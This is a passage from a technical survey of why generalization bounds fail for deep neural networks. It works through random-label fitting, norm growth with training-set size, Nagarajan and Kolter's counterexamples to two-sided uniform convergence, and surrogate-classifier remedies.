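- It is loose if it is far above the true error. A bound of 0.4 for a CIFAR-10 network with a true error of 0.02 is loose but not vacuous.
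- It can move the wrong way, rising as the training set grows although the true error falls.
- It can rank networks wrongly, with a lower value for the worse network.

A perfect estimate of the true error, multiplied by a million, would be useless as a guarantee, but it would still fall at the right rate and rank every network correctly. A theorem can be true even if its bound is too large to be useful, falls at the wrong rate or ranks networks incorrectly, because an upper bound only has to lie above the true error.

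Nagarajan and Kolter list four conditions that a bound would have to meet to explain why deep networks generalize. It should be small, depend on width and depth as the real generalization gap does, apply to the unmodified network that stochastic gradient descent returns, and increase with the share of random labels in the training set. In 2019 they knew of no bound that met all four. They added a fifth condition, that the bound should shrink as fast as the real gap does as the training set grows.

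### The number of weights

Take a network with a million weights, stored at 32 bits each, and 60,000 training examples, the size of the MNIST set of handwritten digits. It takes 32 million bits to name a member of this family, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. The finite-family bound on the gap is

√( 22,200,000 / (2 × 60,000) ) ≈ 13.6.

The confidence term ln(2/δ) adds only about 4 to the 22.2 million. To bring the bound down to 1, we would need about 11 million examples, and for a bound of 0.1 we would need about 1.1 billion. With 60,000 examples, we would get a bound of 0.1 only if each classifier in the family could be described in about 1,700 bits, which is enough for 54 weights.

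The faster rate for classifiers with no training errors does not help here, because it gives a bound of ln|H|/m, or about 370. This is worse than 13.6 because squaring a number above 1 makes it larger. Reaching 0.1 takes fewer examples at the faster rate, but still 222 million.

Part of the 13.6 comes from counting the same classifier many times. With two classes, 60,000 examples have only 2^60,000 possible labellings, so huge numbers of weight settings must produce the same labelling. If we count labellings instead, the Rademacher complexity is at most √(2 ln 2), about 1.18, however many weights there are. This bound is much smaller but still vacuous, and counting labellings cannot give a lower one until the number of examples exceeds the VC dimension.

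With enough training data, the bounds would stop being vacuous. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) states the central theorem of the classical theory, that training error converges uniformly to true error, whatever the data distribution, exactly when the family of classifiers has finite VC dimension. A ReLU architecture with a fixed number of weights meets this condition. The bounds are vacuous because people train such networks on far fewer examples than the theory requires for a useful bound.

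### Fitting random labels

Counting weights could exaggerate the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the training algorithm may reach only part of the family, so the capacity that matters may be smaller than the nominal capacity. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much capacity training can use.

They trained standard image classifiers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and again on a copy in which they had replaced every label with a random one. The architecture, the optimizer and its settings stayed the same, and they turned off explicit regularization, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights. Random labels contain nothing to learn, so they expected training to fail or at least to slow down substantially. Instead, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly:

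| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

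All four networks also reached zero training error on the true labels, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images of pure random noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

The result nearly held on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network, with no settings tuned for the task, matched 95.2% of the random labels. With weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), it still matched 91.2%.

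These results set a minimum value for any valid bound that doesn't depend on the labels. A VC bound depends only on the architecture and the number of examples. A Rademacher bound for the whole architecture also depends on the images, but not on their labels. Both therefore have the same value for true and random labels. On random labels, the Inception network has a gap of about 0.9, so a valid bound must be at least about 0.9, which is the error rate of guessing among ten classes. The same minimum applies on the true labels, where the same architecture has a test error of 14%.

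Rademacher complexity leads to the same conclusion because its definition closely resembles the experiment. A two-class family that can match almost any random signs on the training inputs has a complexity close to 1, so the bound is about 1 or more. The complexity is the average best match over random draws of the signs. Changing one sign changes the best match by at most 2/m, so by McDiarmid's inequality the best match for a single draw is usually close to that average. If a family fits one random two-class labelling of 50,000 images exactly, its complexity is above 0.98 with 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues used ten classes, but they expected the same behaviour for related two-class problems.

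*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) gives a bound that can be computed from the training inputs. The gap between training and test error is at most twice the complexity of the mistakes plus 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). For a family that fits every labelling, the complexity of the mistakes is 1/2, so the bound is about 1.02 with m = 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

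Zhang and colleagues also proved that much smaller networks can fit any labels. A two-layer ReLU network needs only 2m + n weights to do so for m distinct inputs with n coordinates each. The construction uses n weights to project the inputs onto distinct points on a line. Each hidden unit has a threshold just to the left of one of these points, so the first unit is active on every input, the second on all but the first, and so on. We can therefore choose the output weights in order, each fitting one more input without changing the outputs on earlier ones. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped as in the experiment to 2,352 numbers each, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any of the networks above.

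The construction shows that such networks exist, and in the experiment ordinary training found them. Together they rule out a useful bound that has one value for the whole architecture, but not one that depends on the trained weights. One result also suggested that the size of the weights matters. With weight decay, AlexNet failed to fit the random labels, although Inception and the fully connected networks still fit them. The 2017 margin bound reflects the difference between random and true labels, since its normalized margins were clearly smaller for random labels.

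### Norms that grow with the training set

Parameter-count bounds shrink as the number of training examples, m, grows, because the number of weights stays fixed while the √m in the denominator increases. But norm-based bounds replace the number of weights with quantities determined by training, which can grow with m.

Nagarajan and Kolter measured this on MNIST. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 by stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1. They stopped training when the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10. With this stopping rule, they could compare networks trained on different amounts of data and set the margin threshold γ to 10 in every bound while keeping the training term to at most 0.01.

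As the training set size m increased, the test error fell as m^−0.43. The distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m. The bounds divide by √m, which cancels only half of the product's exponent, so the 2017 margin bound and its PAC-Bayes counterpart both grew as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error fell to about 37% of its former value, while the bounds grew by a factor of almost 5.

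The bounds still grew as m^0.48 when Nagarajan and Kolter raised the margin threshold to the median training margin, which grew as m^0.2. This threshold also counts half of the training examples as errors, so the total bound on test error can't be below 0.5.

Measuring distance from a better centre than the initial weights would not have helped much either. When networks were trained from the same initial weights on two independent training sets, the distance between their final weights also grew with the training set size m. Even when the two networks saw the same training set in different orders, the distance between their weights grew as fast as the distance from initialization. Yet the networks on the straight line between the weights from the two independent sets all had the same test error as those at its ends. With more data, training reaches a wider region of weight space where the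 networks predict no worse, but a norm-limited family has to expand to contain that region.

They also checked whether margins were the problem. A network could have a simple decision boundary but produce much larger scores around its training points, in which case any bound based on training margins would fail. In the MNIST networks, the difference between the average training and test margins fell as m^−0.33, and for large m it was well below 10. The trained network's margins therefore carried over to new data reasonably well. The growth appeared only when the proof replaced that network with the worst case over a family of networks.

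The growth depends heavily on how one trains:

| Setting | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, width 1,024, batch size 1 | m^−0.43 | m^0.68 |
| Batch size 32 | m^−0.44 | m^−0.23 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | m^−0.35 | m^−0.066 |

With batches of 32, the bounds fell as the training set size m grew, but with an exponent only about half that of the test error. At a fixed 16,384 examples, larger batches reduced the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, while the test error got slightly worse. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that small batches add noise to the updates, which increases the norms without harming the predictions. Network width mattered less. The bounds grew as m^0.94 at width 128 and as m^0.79 at width 2,000.

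The norms also grew with m under squared loss, which has a minimum at finite weights. The distance from initialization grew as m^0.35 and the product of spectral norms as about m^0.3. The usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the weights grow, therefore cannot be the only cause of the increasing norms.

These measurements are evidence only against particular bounds under particular training settings. Showing that every uniform convergence bound must fail would take a proof, and Nagarajan and Kolter's proof covers only specific constructed examples. Leroux and colleagues overstate that result when they say it proves that, for deep learning, no set of networks fixed before the data arrive can have an informative uniform bound. A single network chosen in advance is such a set, and Hoeffding's inequality gives it a small bound.

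### Norm-based bounds in 2026

For deep networks, norm-based bounds remain far from useful. Bazinet and colleagues computed a bound by Galanti and colleagues for two ordinary image classifiers. For a convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.50%, the bound was 3.14 × 10⁸ percent. For ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%, it was 3.80 × 10²¹ percent. If the norms stayed fixed and the bound fell as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples, the MNIST bound would fall below 100% only with about 10¹³ times as much data. Bazinet and colleagues attribute these large values to cross-entropy training, which drives up the weight norms. Most of the informative bounds they review apply to a compressed, randomized or otherwise modified network instead of the original.

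The bounds are vacuous in large part because of depth. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) work through a favourable case for bounds based on the product of Frobenius norms. Suppose every weight matrix has rank r and all its non-zero singular values equal 1. Each Frobenius norm is then √r, and the number of examples needed grows as r^L for L layers. With ten layers of rank 10, the bound would require ten billion examples, before counting other factors.

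The product of spectral norms in the 2017 bounds would be only 1 in this case. But if each spectral norm were 3, ten layers would multiply the bound by 59,049, unless the margins also grew. Ledent and colleagues call the 2017 bounds "largely vacuous by large margins". Their own bounds take advantage of low-rank weight matrices. In the most favourable setting, they require on the order of NrL² examples, where N is the width, r the rank and L the number of layers. For ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, this is a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A bound based on the number of parameters would require about a hundred million.

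Bounds for networks with a single hidden layer have come much closer to being informative. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine the path norm with distance from initialization. For a network with one output, their measure is

κ = Σ_j |v_j| · ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖,

where w_j holds the incoming weights of hidden unit j, w_j⁰ holds their initial values, and v_j is the unit's outgoing weight. A unit that training barely moves contributes almost nothing, however large its weights are. For inputs of length 1, the gap is at most of order κ/√m plus a term for the initial hidden layer and a confidence term. With a common way of drawing the initial weights, the initial-layer term does not increase with the width.

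Earlier bounds of this kind multiplied a norm of the whole change in the hidden layer by a norm of the output layer. Suppose there are N hidden units, each with an outgoing weight of 1/√N, and training moves the incoming weights of one unit by a distance of 1. The product of the two Frobenius norms is 1, but κ is only 1/√N. The proof keeps the bound's dependence on this smaller quantity by considering hidden units separately. It groups the possible changes to a unit's weights by distance, in ranges that double in size, and bounds the change in the unit's output relative to the distance moved. Combining the units and ranges adds only a logarithmic factor in the width.

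Lei and Xie evaluated the bound, with all its constants, on two binary classification tasks, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in 13,007 MNIST images and telling airplanes from automobiles in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their widest MNIST network had 2¹⁸ hidden units and more than 200 million weights. The bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks, and none of the earlier bounds in their comparison did so in all settings.

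This is a large improvement on bounds in the millions, but a value below 1 is still a weak guarantee for two classes, where guessing achieves 0.5. The bound also covers only the gap, so the average training loss must be added to it. That loss is a ramp loss with threshold 1, which penalizes correct answers with small margins as well as mistakes. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the MNIST data or 50 through CIFAR-10, so the networks did not have to fit every training example. The batches contained 256 examples, and in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments larger batches kept the norms smaller. Lei and Xie varied the width but not the number of examples, so it remains open whether their bound falls as fast as the error when there is more data.

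For deep fully connected networks, Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid products of norms by measuring how many directions the outputs of each layer actually occupy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on the gap is

√( (1/m) Σ (N_l + N_{l−1}) r_l ),

where N_l is the width of layer l and r_l is the effective number of directions among the inputs to that layer. For ten layers of width 1,000 and 60,000 examples, this is about 18 if the inputs to every layer use all 1,000 directions, and 1.8 if they use 10. It falls below 1 only if the average is under 3. Such low values may be realistic, since in their experiments most layers of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective rank near zero, and the measure decreased as networks grew.

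The unconditional version of the theorem also involves the network's features on the unknown data distribution, so nobody can compute it from the training set. The computable version assumes that the directions visible in the training sample match those of the distribution closely enough. Li and Xu leave it as an open problem to derive this condition from natural properties of the features.

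## Good classifiers that no two-sided uniform bound can certify

The bounds so far cover families that contain many classifiers training would never return. Removing those classifiers does not always make the bound small. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples in which every classifier left in the family predicts almost perfectly, yet any two-sided uniform convergence bound over the family is close to 1.

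### The smallest family a bound can use

Suppose the data distribution D, the number of examples m and the learning algorithm, including its random starting weights, are fixed. Each training set S then leads to exactly one classifier, h_S. For a uniform bound over a family of classifiers to apply to the trained classifier with probability 1 − δ, the family must contain h_S for every S in a collection 𝒞 of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, but it needs no other members.

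Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound as the smallest ε for which some such collection 𝒞 satisfies

|err_D(h_S) − err_T(h_S)| ≤ ε for every S and T in 𝒞.

Here S is the training set that produced the classifier, and T is the data set on which we measure its error. We care about the gap when T = S, but uniform convergence also requires the inequality to hold for every other pair (S, T).

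Nobody could compute this bound in practice, because it requires knowing D and what the algorithm would output on every possible training set. But it is a lower limit on every two-sided bound over a fixed family that contains the algorithm's typical outputs, whether that bound uses norms, margins or anything else. Any such bound covers at least these classifiers, so if this one is close to 1, the others are too.

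### Why each classifier cannot have its own exceptions

Under Hoeffding's inequality, each classifier can have its own rare set of misleading samples. A uniform bound can also exclude some samples, but they must be the same ones for all classifiers. Nagarajan and Kolter illustrate the difference with an artificial learner.

Let the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution centred at zero, and let h* be the correct labelling rule. Given a training set S with inputs x₁, …, x_m, the learner returns a classifier h_S that agrees with h* except at the m points −x₁, …, −x_m, which it labels incorrectly. Training inputs and fresh inputs almost surely avoid these points, so h_S has zero training error and zero true error. Negating every input in S and giving the new inputs their correct labels produces a data set S′. S′ is a bad data set for h_S, which gets every example in it wrong, and it is exactly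 as likely as S because the Gaussian is symmetric.

For this one classifier, we could exclude S′ from 𝒞 without lowering the probability of 𝒞, since any single data set has probability zero. But S′ is also a possible training set, and the classifier trained on it gets everything in S wrong. To avoid every such conflict, 𝒞 would have to leave out S or S′ from each pair, and so at least half of the total probability. If δ is below 1/2, 𝒞 therefore contains both data sets of some pair, so ε must be 1.

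### A linear classifier with a million noise coordinates

The same thing happens with a much more ordinary learner. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, each input has two parts:

- The signal x₁ has a small, fixed number of coordinates, K. It equals 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1, equally likely) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m.
- The noise x₂ has D coordinates (D is a number here, not the distribution). Each is an independent Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 32/D, whatever the label.

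The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example, which adds y times the input to the weights. After m examples, the signal weights are w₁ = 2mu and the noise weights are w₂ = Σ y_i x₂⁽ⁱ⁾. Each example adds the same vector, 2u, to w₁, while w₂ is a sum of unrelated random vectors.

With m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the signal part of the output, multiplied by the label, is 4m‖u‖² = 4 on any example. The noise part depends on whether the example was in the training set. The squared length of a noise vector is about 32, while the inner product of two independent noise vectors is typically about 0.03 in magnitude. A thousand such products with random signs add up to about ±1.

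| Example | Signal part | Noise part | Output times label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 ± 1 |
| Fresh example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 ± 1 |

The classifier misclassifies a fresh example only if the noise part falls below −4, about four standard deviations from its mean, so its true error is about 4 in 100,000. But if we negate the noise in every training example and keep the signals and labels, the classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong. Negating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution, so the negated data set is as likely as the original training set.

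The proof then goes as follows for any collection 𝒞 with probability at least 1 − δ:

1. A random training set S lies outside 𝒞 with probability at most δ.
2. Its noise-negated version S′ has the same distribution, so it also lies outside 𝒞 with probability at most δ.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, h_S has a true error of at most a small number ε₀.
4. With probability at least 1 − 2δ/3, h_S gets all of S′ wrong.
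5. The chances of failure add up to less than 4δ. If δ is below 1/4, some S must satisfy all four conditions. For this S, the true error is at most ε₀ and the error on S′ is 1, so the tightest bound is at least 1 − ε₀.

The theorem's explicit constants are conservative and would require more than ten million noise coordinates here. With one million, the figures in the table are enough to check the conditions directly. An output on the bad data set would have to deviate from its mean by about 28 standard deviations to give the correct label, so conditions 3 and 4 are practically certain to hold, with ε₀ close to 0.00004. The tightest two-sided uniform bound is about 0.99996.

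The usual norm bound fails too. The weight vector has length 6√m, or about 190, and the inputs have length about 5.66. With the margin threshold γ set to 36, the typical training margin, the complexity term from the two-class margin bound is

2 × 190 × 5.66 / (36 × √1,000) ≈ 1.9.

It stays at 1.9 for every m, because the length of the weight vector grows as √m and cancels the √m in the denominator. The theorem rules out improving on this by using more of what we know about the weights, for example by fixing w₁ at its learned value and admitting only typical Gaussian vectors for w₂. The tightest bound already uses all such knowledge.

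Two-sided bounds do no better when they give each classifier its own value. For most training sets S, the bad data set S′ is also in 𝒞, so the value for h_S must be close to 1.

The true error in this example rises with more data, because w₂ accumulates more noise. With D still at one million and m = 10,000, the noise part on fresh examples has a standard deviation of 3.2 and the true error is about 11%. This rise looks unrealistic, but Nagarajan and Kolter call it a minor artefact. If the learner had to estimate the signal direction from imperfect examples, the error would include a term of order √(K/m). For large enough D, that term would dominate and the total error would fall as m grew.

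### The same trick in other models

A million noise coordinates for a thousand examples may seem extravagant, but Nagarajan and Kolter's second proved example needs D to be only a multiple of ln m. It is an infinitely wide network with exponential activations, in which only the output weights change. After one gradient step per example, the network's output at a point z is

h(z) = Σ y_i exp(‖(z + x⁽ⁱ⁾)/2‖²).

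The inputs have D signal coordinates, with total length √D/2, and D noise coordinates with variance 1. We build the bad data set by keeping the noise of each training example and negating its signal and label. The training example that shares a bad point's noise contributes about e^D to the output, with the wrong sign, while every other training example contributes at most about e^(0.75D). Once e^(0.25D) is well above the training set size m, that one contribution outweighs the rest, and every bad point is misclassified. A fresh point shares its noise with no training example, and the examples of the correct class dominate the output.

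*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) extends the argument to linear regression with noisy labels. The inputs have a few useful features and a very large number of "junk" features, and the learner fits the labels exactly. In the simplest case there are no useful features, so the labels y are pure noise with variance σ². Suppose the learner trains on the negated inputs −X and finds weights w with −Xw = y. On the original inputs X, it then predicts −y where the labels are y, so its average squared error is 4σ². On fresh data, its error is close to σ², the lowest possible value. The gap is therefore 3σ², but a bound would have to approach σ² to explain the good performance. The paper's theorem covers any learner that approaches the lowest possible error and whose weights on the useful features stay the same when the junk features change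 sign, including the learner that picks the exact fit with the smallest norm.

### Two concentric spheres

The linear example uses designated noise coordinates and a hand-written learning rule. To test whether ordinary training produces the same effect, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points drawn uniformly from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions. Both spheres were centred at the origin, with radius 1 for one class and 1.1 for the other. They used stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64 and trained until the network classified 99% of the training examples with a margin of at least 10.

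As the number of training examples m rose from about 4,000 to about 65,000, the test error fell roughly as m^−0.5. The bad data set consists of every training point moved along its ray from the origin to the other sphere, with its label flipped. When the two classes are equally common, this set has the same distribution as the original data. The network misclassified all of it at every training set size in that range, although it was not trained to do so.

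Plots of the decision boundary show how this can happen. In a plane through two random test points, the boundary runs between the spheres. Near a training point, it bulges out and takes in the nearest part of the other sphere. These bulges cover so little of the spheres that new points almost never land in one. Every point in the bad data set, however, lies inside a bulge.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks trained by gradient descent generally have decision boundaries that are simple at a large scale but have many small fluctuations whose positions depend on the training set. By analogy with the linear example, they picture the learned function as a sum of two parts. The first determines the label of most inputs and might have a small uniform bound of its own. The second retains details of the particular training set and hardly affects predictions on fresh inputs. This would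 also explain why compressed or randomized networks have had better bounds, since compressing or randomizing a network may suppress the second part. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019) develops a related approach. It applies uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate classifier and separately bounds the difference between the surrogate and the trained classifier.

The conjecture goes well beyond the evidence. There is a proof for the linear and exponential models. For the spheres, the complete misclassification was measured rather than proved, and the rest of the argument follows from it. For MNIST, Nagarajan and Kolter measured norms, margins and bounds but did not construct a bad data set.

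### The bound has to be two-sided

In all these examples, the classifier has a low true error but a high error on one particular sample. Only a two-sided bound has to allow for a difference in that direction. Nagarajan and Kolter themselves state the restriction to two-sided bounds, and Zhou and colleagues call a high sample error with a low true error "not a particularly concerning failure mode".

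They also point out that a one-sided version of the tightest bound is uninformative. Let 𝒞 contain only the training sets whose classifiers have a low true error. In the linear example, that is almost all of them. The true error of these classifiers is at most about 0.00004, so it can't exceed the error on any sample by more than that. But this small bound explains nothing, since we had to know the true errors to choose 𝒞. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a question of viewpoint, whether one proves uniform convergence first and deduces good performance from it, or the other way round.

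Nagarajan and Kolter defend their focus on two-sided bounds by arguing that existing proof techniques control both directions, even when the final theorem mentions only one. The margin bound is a good example. Its conclusion is one-sided, but its proof bounds the gap in ramp loss, and the usual techniques do this in both directions. The numbers in the linear example show the difficulty:

- With γ = 1, the ramp loss is almost zero on both training and fresh examples. It is 1 on the bad data set, so a two-sided bound on the gap is close to 1.
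- With γ = 36, the average ramp loss on fresh examples is already about 0.89, because their margins are only about 4. Any valid bound on that loss has to be at least as large.
- The best compromise is γ = 8. The ramp loss on fresh examples is then about 0.5, and on the bad data set it is still 1, so the gap and the resulting guarantee are both at least about 0.5.

Nagarajan and Kolter prove in general that, for any γ, the guarantee cannot reliably fall below 1/2, which is the error rate of guessing between two equally common classes.

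PAC-Bayes bounds are a harder case, because authors usually present them as one-sided. These bounds apply to a random network, and Nagarajan and Kolter find that two standard ways of converting them into bounds for an ordinary network both involve two-sided convergence. In the linear example, one of these conversions gives a bound of at least about e^(−3/2), or 0.22, if δ is below 1/12. They call this nearly vacuous. It is thousands of times the true error, but 0.22 would still beat guessing between two classes, so this result is weaker than the main theorem. They suspect, but do not prove, that no other conversion would be purely one-sided. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) derives a PAC-Bayes bound from a one-sided analysis of classifiers with no training errors, and claims that this avoids the limitation.

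*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) proves that one-sided bounds can also fail when they must hold for every data distribution in a class. The 2019 theorem, by contrast, allows the bound to be tailored to a single distribution.

### Training without regularization

None of the examples uses explicit regularization. In the conference reviews of Nagarajan and Kolter, one reviewer called the construction "a bit of a 'straw man'" for this reason. Regularization is meant to keep the weights small, so a failure without it doesn't show that uniform bounds fail for learners that control their capacity. The reviewer raised the score to 8 after Nagarajan and Kolter replied that many earlier papers had studied the unregularized setting and that networks often generalize well in it. The reviewer still wanted to know whether a very small penalty, such as 10⁻⁵, would restore a useful uniform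 bound.

The published paper says that uniform convergence may still work when training includes weight decay or another explicit penalty, but it gives no example either way. In the linear model, at least, small weights alone would not be enough. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor changes no predicted labels, so the true error stays near zero and the error on the bad data set stays at 1. A useful penalty would have to reduce the noise weights relative to the signal weights. Setting the noise weights w₂ to zero leaves a classifier with only K weights and a small bound.

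### How special are the spheres?

The bad data set has to be about as likely as a real training set, and in each example a symmetry of the distribution guarantees this. Photographs have no obvious counterpart to negating the noise or changing the radius, and it is not known whether any transformation keeps photographs realistic and makes a good network fail on all of them.

The effect also depends on the settings. Nagarajan and Kolter report that it disappears if the outer sphere has radius 2, and the network then makes no mistakes on the test data or the projected points. The effect also weakens when the training set is too large relative to the network's width and the data's dimension. Nagarajan and Kolter argue informally that small fluctuations could remain in such cases. Two closer spheres inside these fluctuations would then give a bad data set for a different distribution, and a bound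 required to hold for both distributions would still be vacuous.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, explained what causes the effect. They analysed infinitely wide ReLU networks trained with squared loss, for which the trained function has an exact formula. The only bias in their networks is the output bias, a constant added to the final score.

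In such a network, the output along any ray from the origin is a straight line. If b is the trained network's output for an all-zero input, then

f(αx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)b for every α > 0.

Label the inner sphere +1 and the outer sphere −1, with radii 1 and 1.1. Training fits these labels exactly. A training point on the inner sphere therefore has output 1, and its projection onto the outer sphere has output 1.1 − 0.1b. For the projection to get the correct, negative sign, b must exceed 11. For a training point on the outer sphere, the projection onto the inner sphere comes out positive only if b exceeds 10. This leaves three possible outcomes for the bad data set:

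- If b is below 10, the network misclassifies every point.
- If b is between 10 and 11, it gets right exactly those points that started on the outer sphere, about half of them when the classes are balanced.
- If b is above 11, it gets every point right.

With b = 5, for example, the output on the ray through an inner training point reaches zero at radius 1.25, outside both spheres. On the ray through an outer training point, it reaches zero at about 0.92, inside both. On a ray where the output is midway between these two, it reaches zero at about 1.06, between the spheres, where the boundary should be. If fresh points lie on rays like this one, the network can classify them correctly and still misclassify all the projected training points.

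More training data and a larger initial scale for the output bias both raise b. In a calculation that replaces the network's kernel matrix (the table of similarities between training points) with its average, b tends to 21 as the training set grows. At b = 21, the output can be 21 − 20r at radius r, which is +1 on one sphere and −1 on the other, so the effect should vanish beyond a critical number of examples. For a fixed training set, b rises with the initial bias scale up to a limit that depends on the data. Bachmann and colleagues describe a larger bias as a complete remedy, and it was one in their experiments, but their theorem does not guarantee that this limit is above the upper threshold for every training set.

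In tests with 100 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.11, the accuracy on the projected points jumped where the theory predicted. A finite network of width 1,000, trained with squared loss, showed the same jumps as the bias increased. The original experiment used 1,000 dimensions, 100,000 hidden units and cross-entropy loss. The critical sample size for that network is unknown but exceeds 65,000 examples.

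Bachmann and colleagues also tried separating a network into a clean part, like w₁ in the linear example, and a noisy part. They split the trained function into the natural components of its kernel. A single component was enough for perfect training and test accuracy, but at small sample sizes neither it nor any combination they tried did better than guessing on the projected points. This counts against the most obvious way of finding the clean part, but not against every way.

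They conclude that the problem comes from data in which only the distance from the origin matters, and that it "does not translate to other datasets directly". They argue convincingly that the spheres are unusual, since a ReLU network relies mainly on direction, which is useless here. But they didn't test other kinds of data. Classifying the projected points correctly also doesn't guarantee a small uniform bound, because the network might still fail on some other data set. The reply doesn't affect the two theorems about the linear and exponential examples, since those examples don't involve concentric spheres.

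### How readers took the result

One of the three initial reviewers of Nagarajan and Kolter's paper wrote of the claim in its title, "I don't think that the claim is correct", but gave no objection to the proofs. According to the area chair's summary, the other two initial reviews were strong, and a further reviewer, brought in to settle the disagreement, sided with them. The area chair called the result "catastrophic for two-sided generalization error", which is strong language but correctly limited to the two-sided case.

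One reviewer accepted the proofs but questioned their relevance to real networks. In the linear example, the scores are much larger around the training points than elsewhere, with margins of 36 on the training data and 4 on fresh data. Nagarajan and Kolter call this pattern pseudo-overfitting, and they had reported that it was limited in their MNIST networks. In the final version, they acknowledge that the linear example has a lot of it, but reply that the proof does not depend on it because the bound also fails for plain classification error, which ignores the size of the scores. In the spheres experiment, the average margins on training and test data approach each other as the training set grows, though more slowly than on MNIST. This answers the logical objection, but it is still unclear how closely the examples resemble networks trained on photographs.

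The paper concludes that its findings "cast doubt" on whether uniform convergence can fully explain generalization, and it recommends other tools, such as stability analysis, which studies how much the trained classifier changes when one training example changes. Nagarajan writes in his 2021 thesis that the failure occurs "in some example overparameterized settings", and *Generalization bounds for deep learning* says that two-sided bounds are loose for certain families of data distributions. Some commentators have gone much further and said that the paper killed deep learning theory.

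The result is also consistent with the classical theorem that a family of two-class classifiers is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds for it. Learnability in this sense requires some algorithm to do nearly as well as the best member of the family on every distribution, while the examples need only one algorithm to succeed on one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter show informally that the family of classifiers in the linear example is not learnable in the classical sense. They take a sample with all its labels flipped and build a distribution that puts half its weight on that sample. Some member of the family fits this distribution almost perfectly, but a learner that has seen only part of the flipped sample typically has an error of at least 1/16.

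Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 proof already restricts the family to networks that training produces on real data. In their 2026 survey, Leroux and colleagues mistakenly write that the result holds because fixed families contain models that "simply memorize random noise". That is the problem Zhang and colleagues found with random labels, and the restriction avoids it. The classifiers in the linear example do carry traces of their training noise, in w₂, but almost every one of them has a true error of about 4 in 100,000. Removing the few exceptions would leave the two-sided bound close to 1.

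## Bounding a simplified classifier or the set that training visits

In the linear example, the two-sided bound fails because of noise weights that hardly affect predictions on new inputs. Uniform convergence can still help if we apply it to a classifier without those weights. We can also keep the trained network and let the family of classifiers depend on the training set.

### Splitting the error

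Let h be the trained classifier and g a simpler classifier built from it, called a surrogate. The true error of h is

err_D(h) = err_D(g) + ( err_D(h) − err_D(g) ).

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, by Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, applies uniform convergence only to the surrogate. If ε is a uniform convergence bound for the surrogates that training could produce, then err_D(g) is at most err_S(g) + ε. Bounding the difference in brackets requires a separate argument.

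A surrogate for the linear classifier can keep the signal weights w₁ and set the noise weights w₂ to zero. Its output times the label is then 4 on every example in the training set, the bad data set and fresh data, so it makes no mistakes. Every training set produces the same w₁, so the family of surrogates has only one member. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the family's two-sided bound is about 0.04, compared with 0.99996 for the original classifiers. If the learner had to estimate the signal direction from imperfect examples, the family would contain linear rules with K weights, and the bound would be of order √(K/m), ignoring logarithms.

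The surrogate makes no mistakes, so the difference between the two true errors is the original's entire true error, and uniform convergence accounts for none of it. We calculate this error from how often the noise outweighs the signal on a fresh example, which gives about 0.004% for 1,000 training examples and 11% for 10,000.

A two-sided uniform bound cannot control the difference either, because the two classifiers disagree on the entire bad data set. The calculation works because we know that the noise is Gaussian and unrelated to the label. We know nothing comparable about photographs. A bound for a compressed or simplified network applies only to that network unless we can also control the difference. If we can, the argument explains the original classifier, but part of the explanation comes from outside uniform convergence. Negrea and colleagues accept this division and present their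 method as a way to separate the two parts.

### Removing noise and forgetting data

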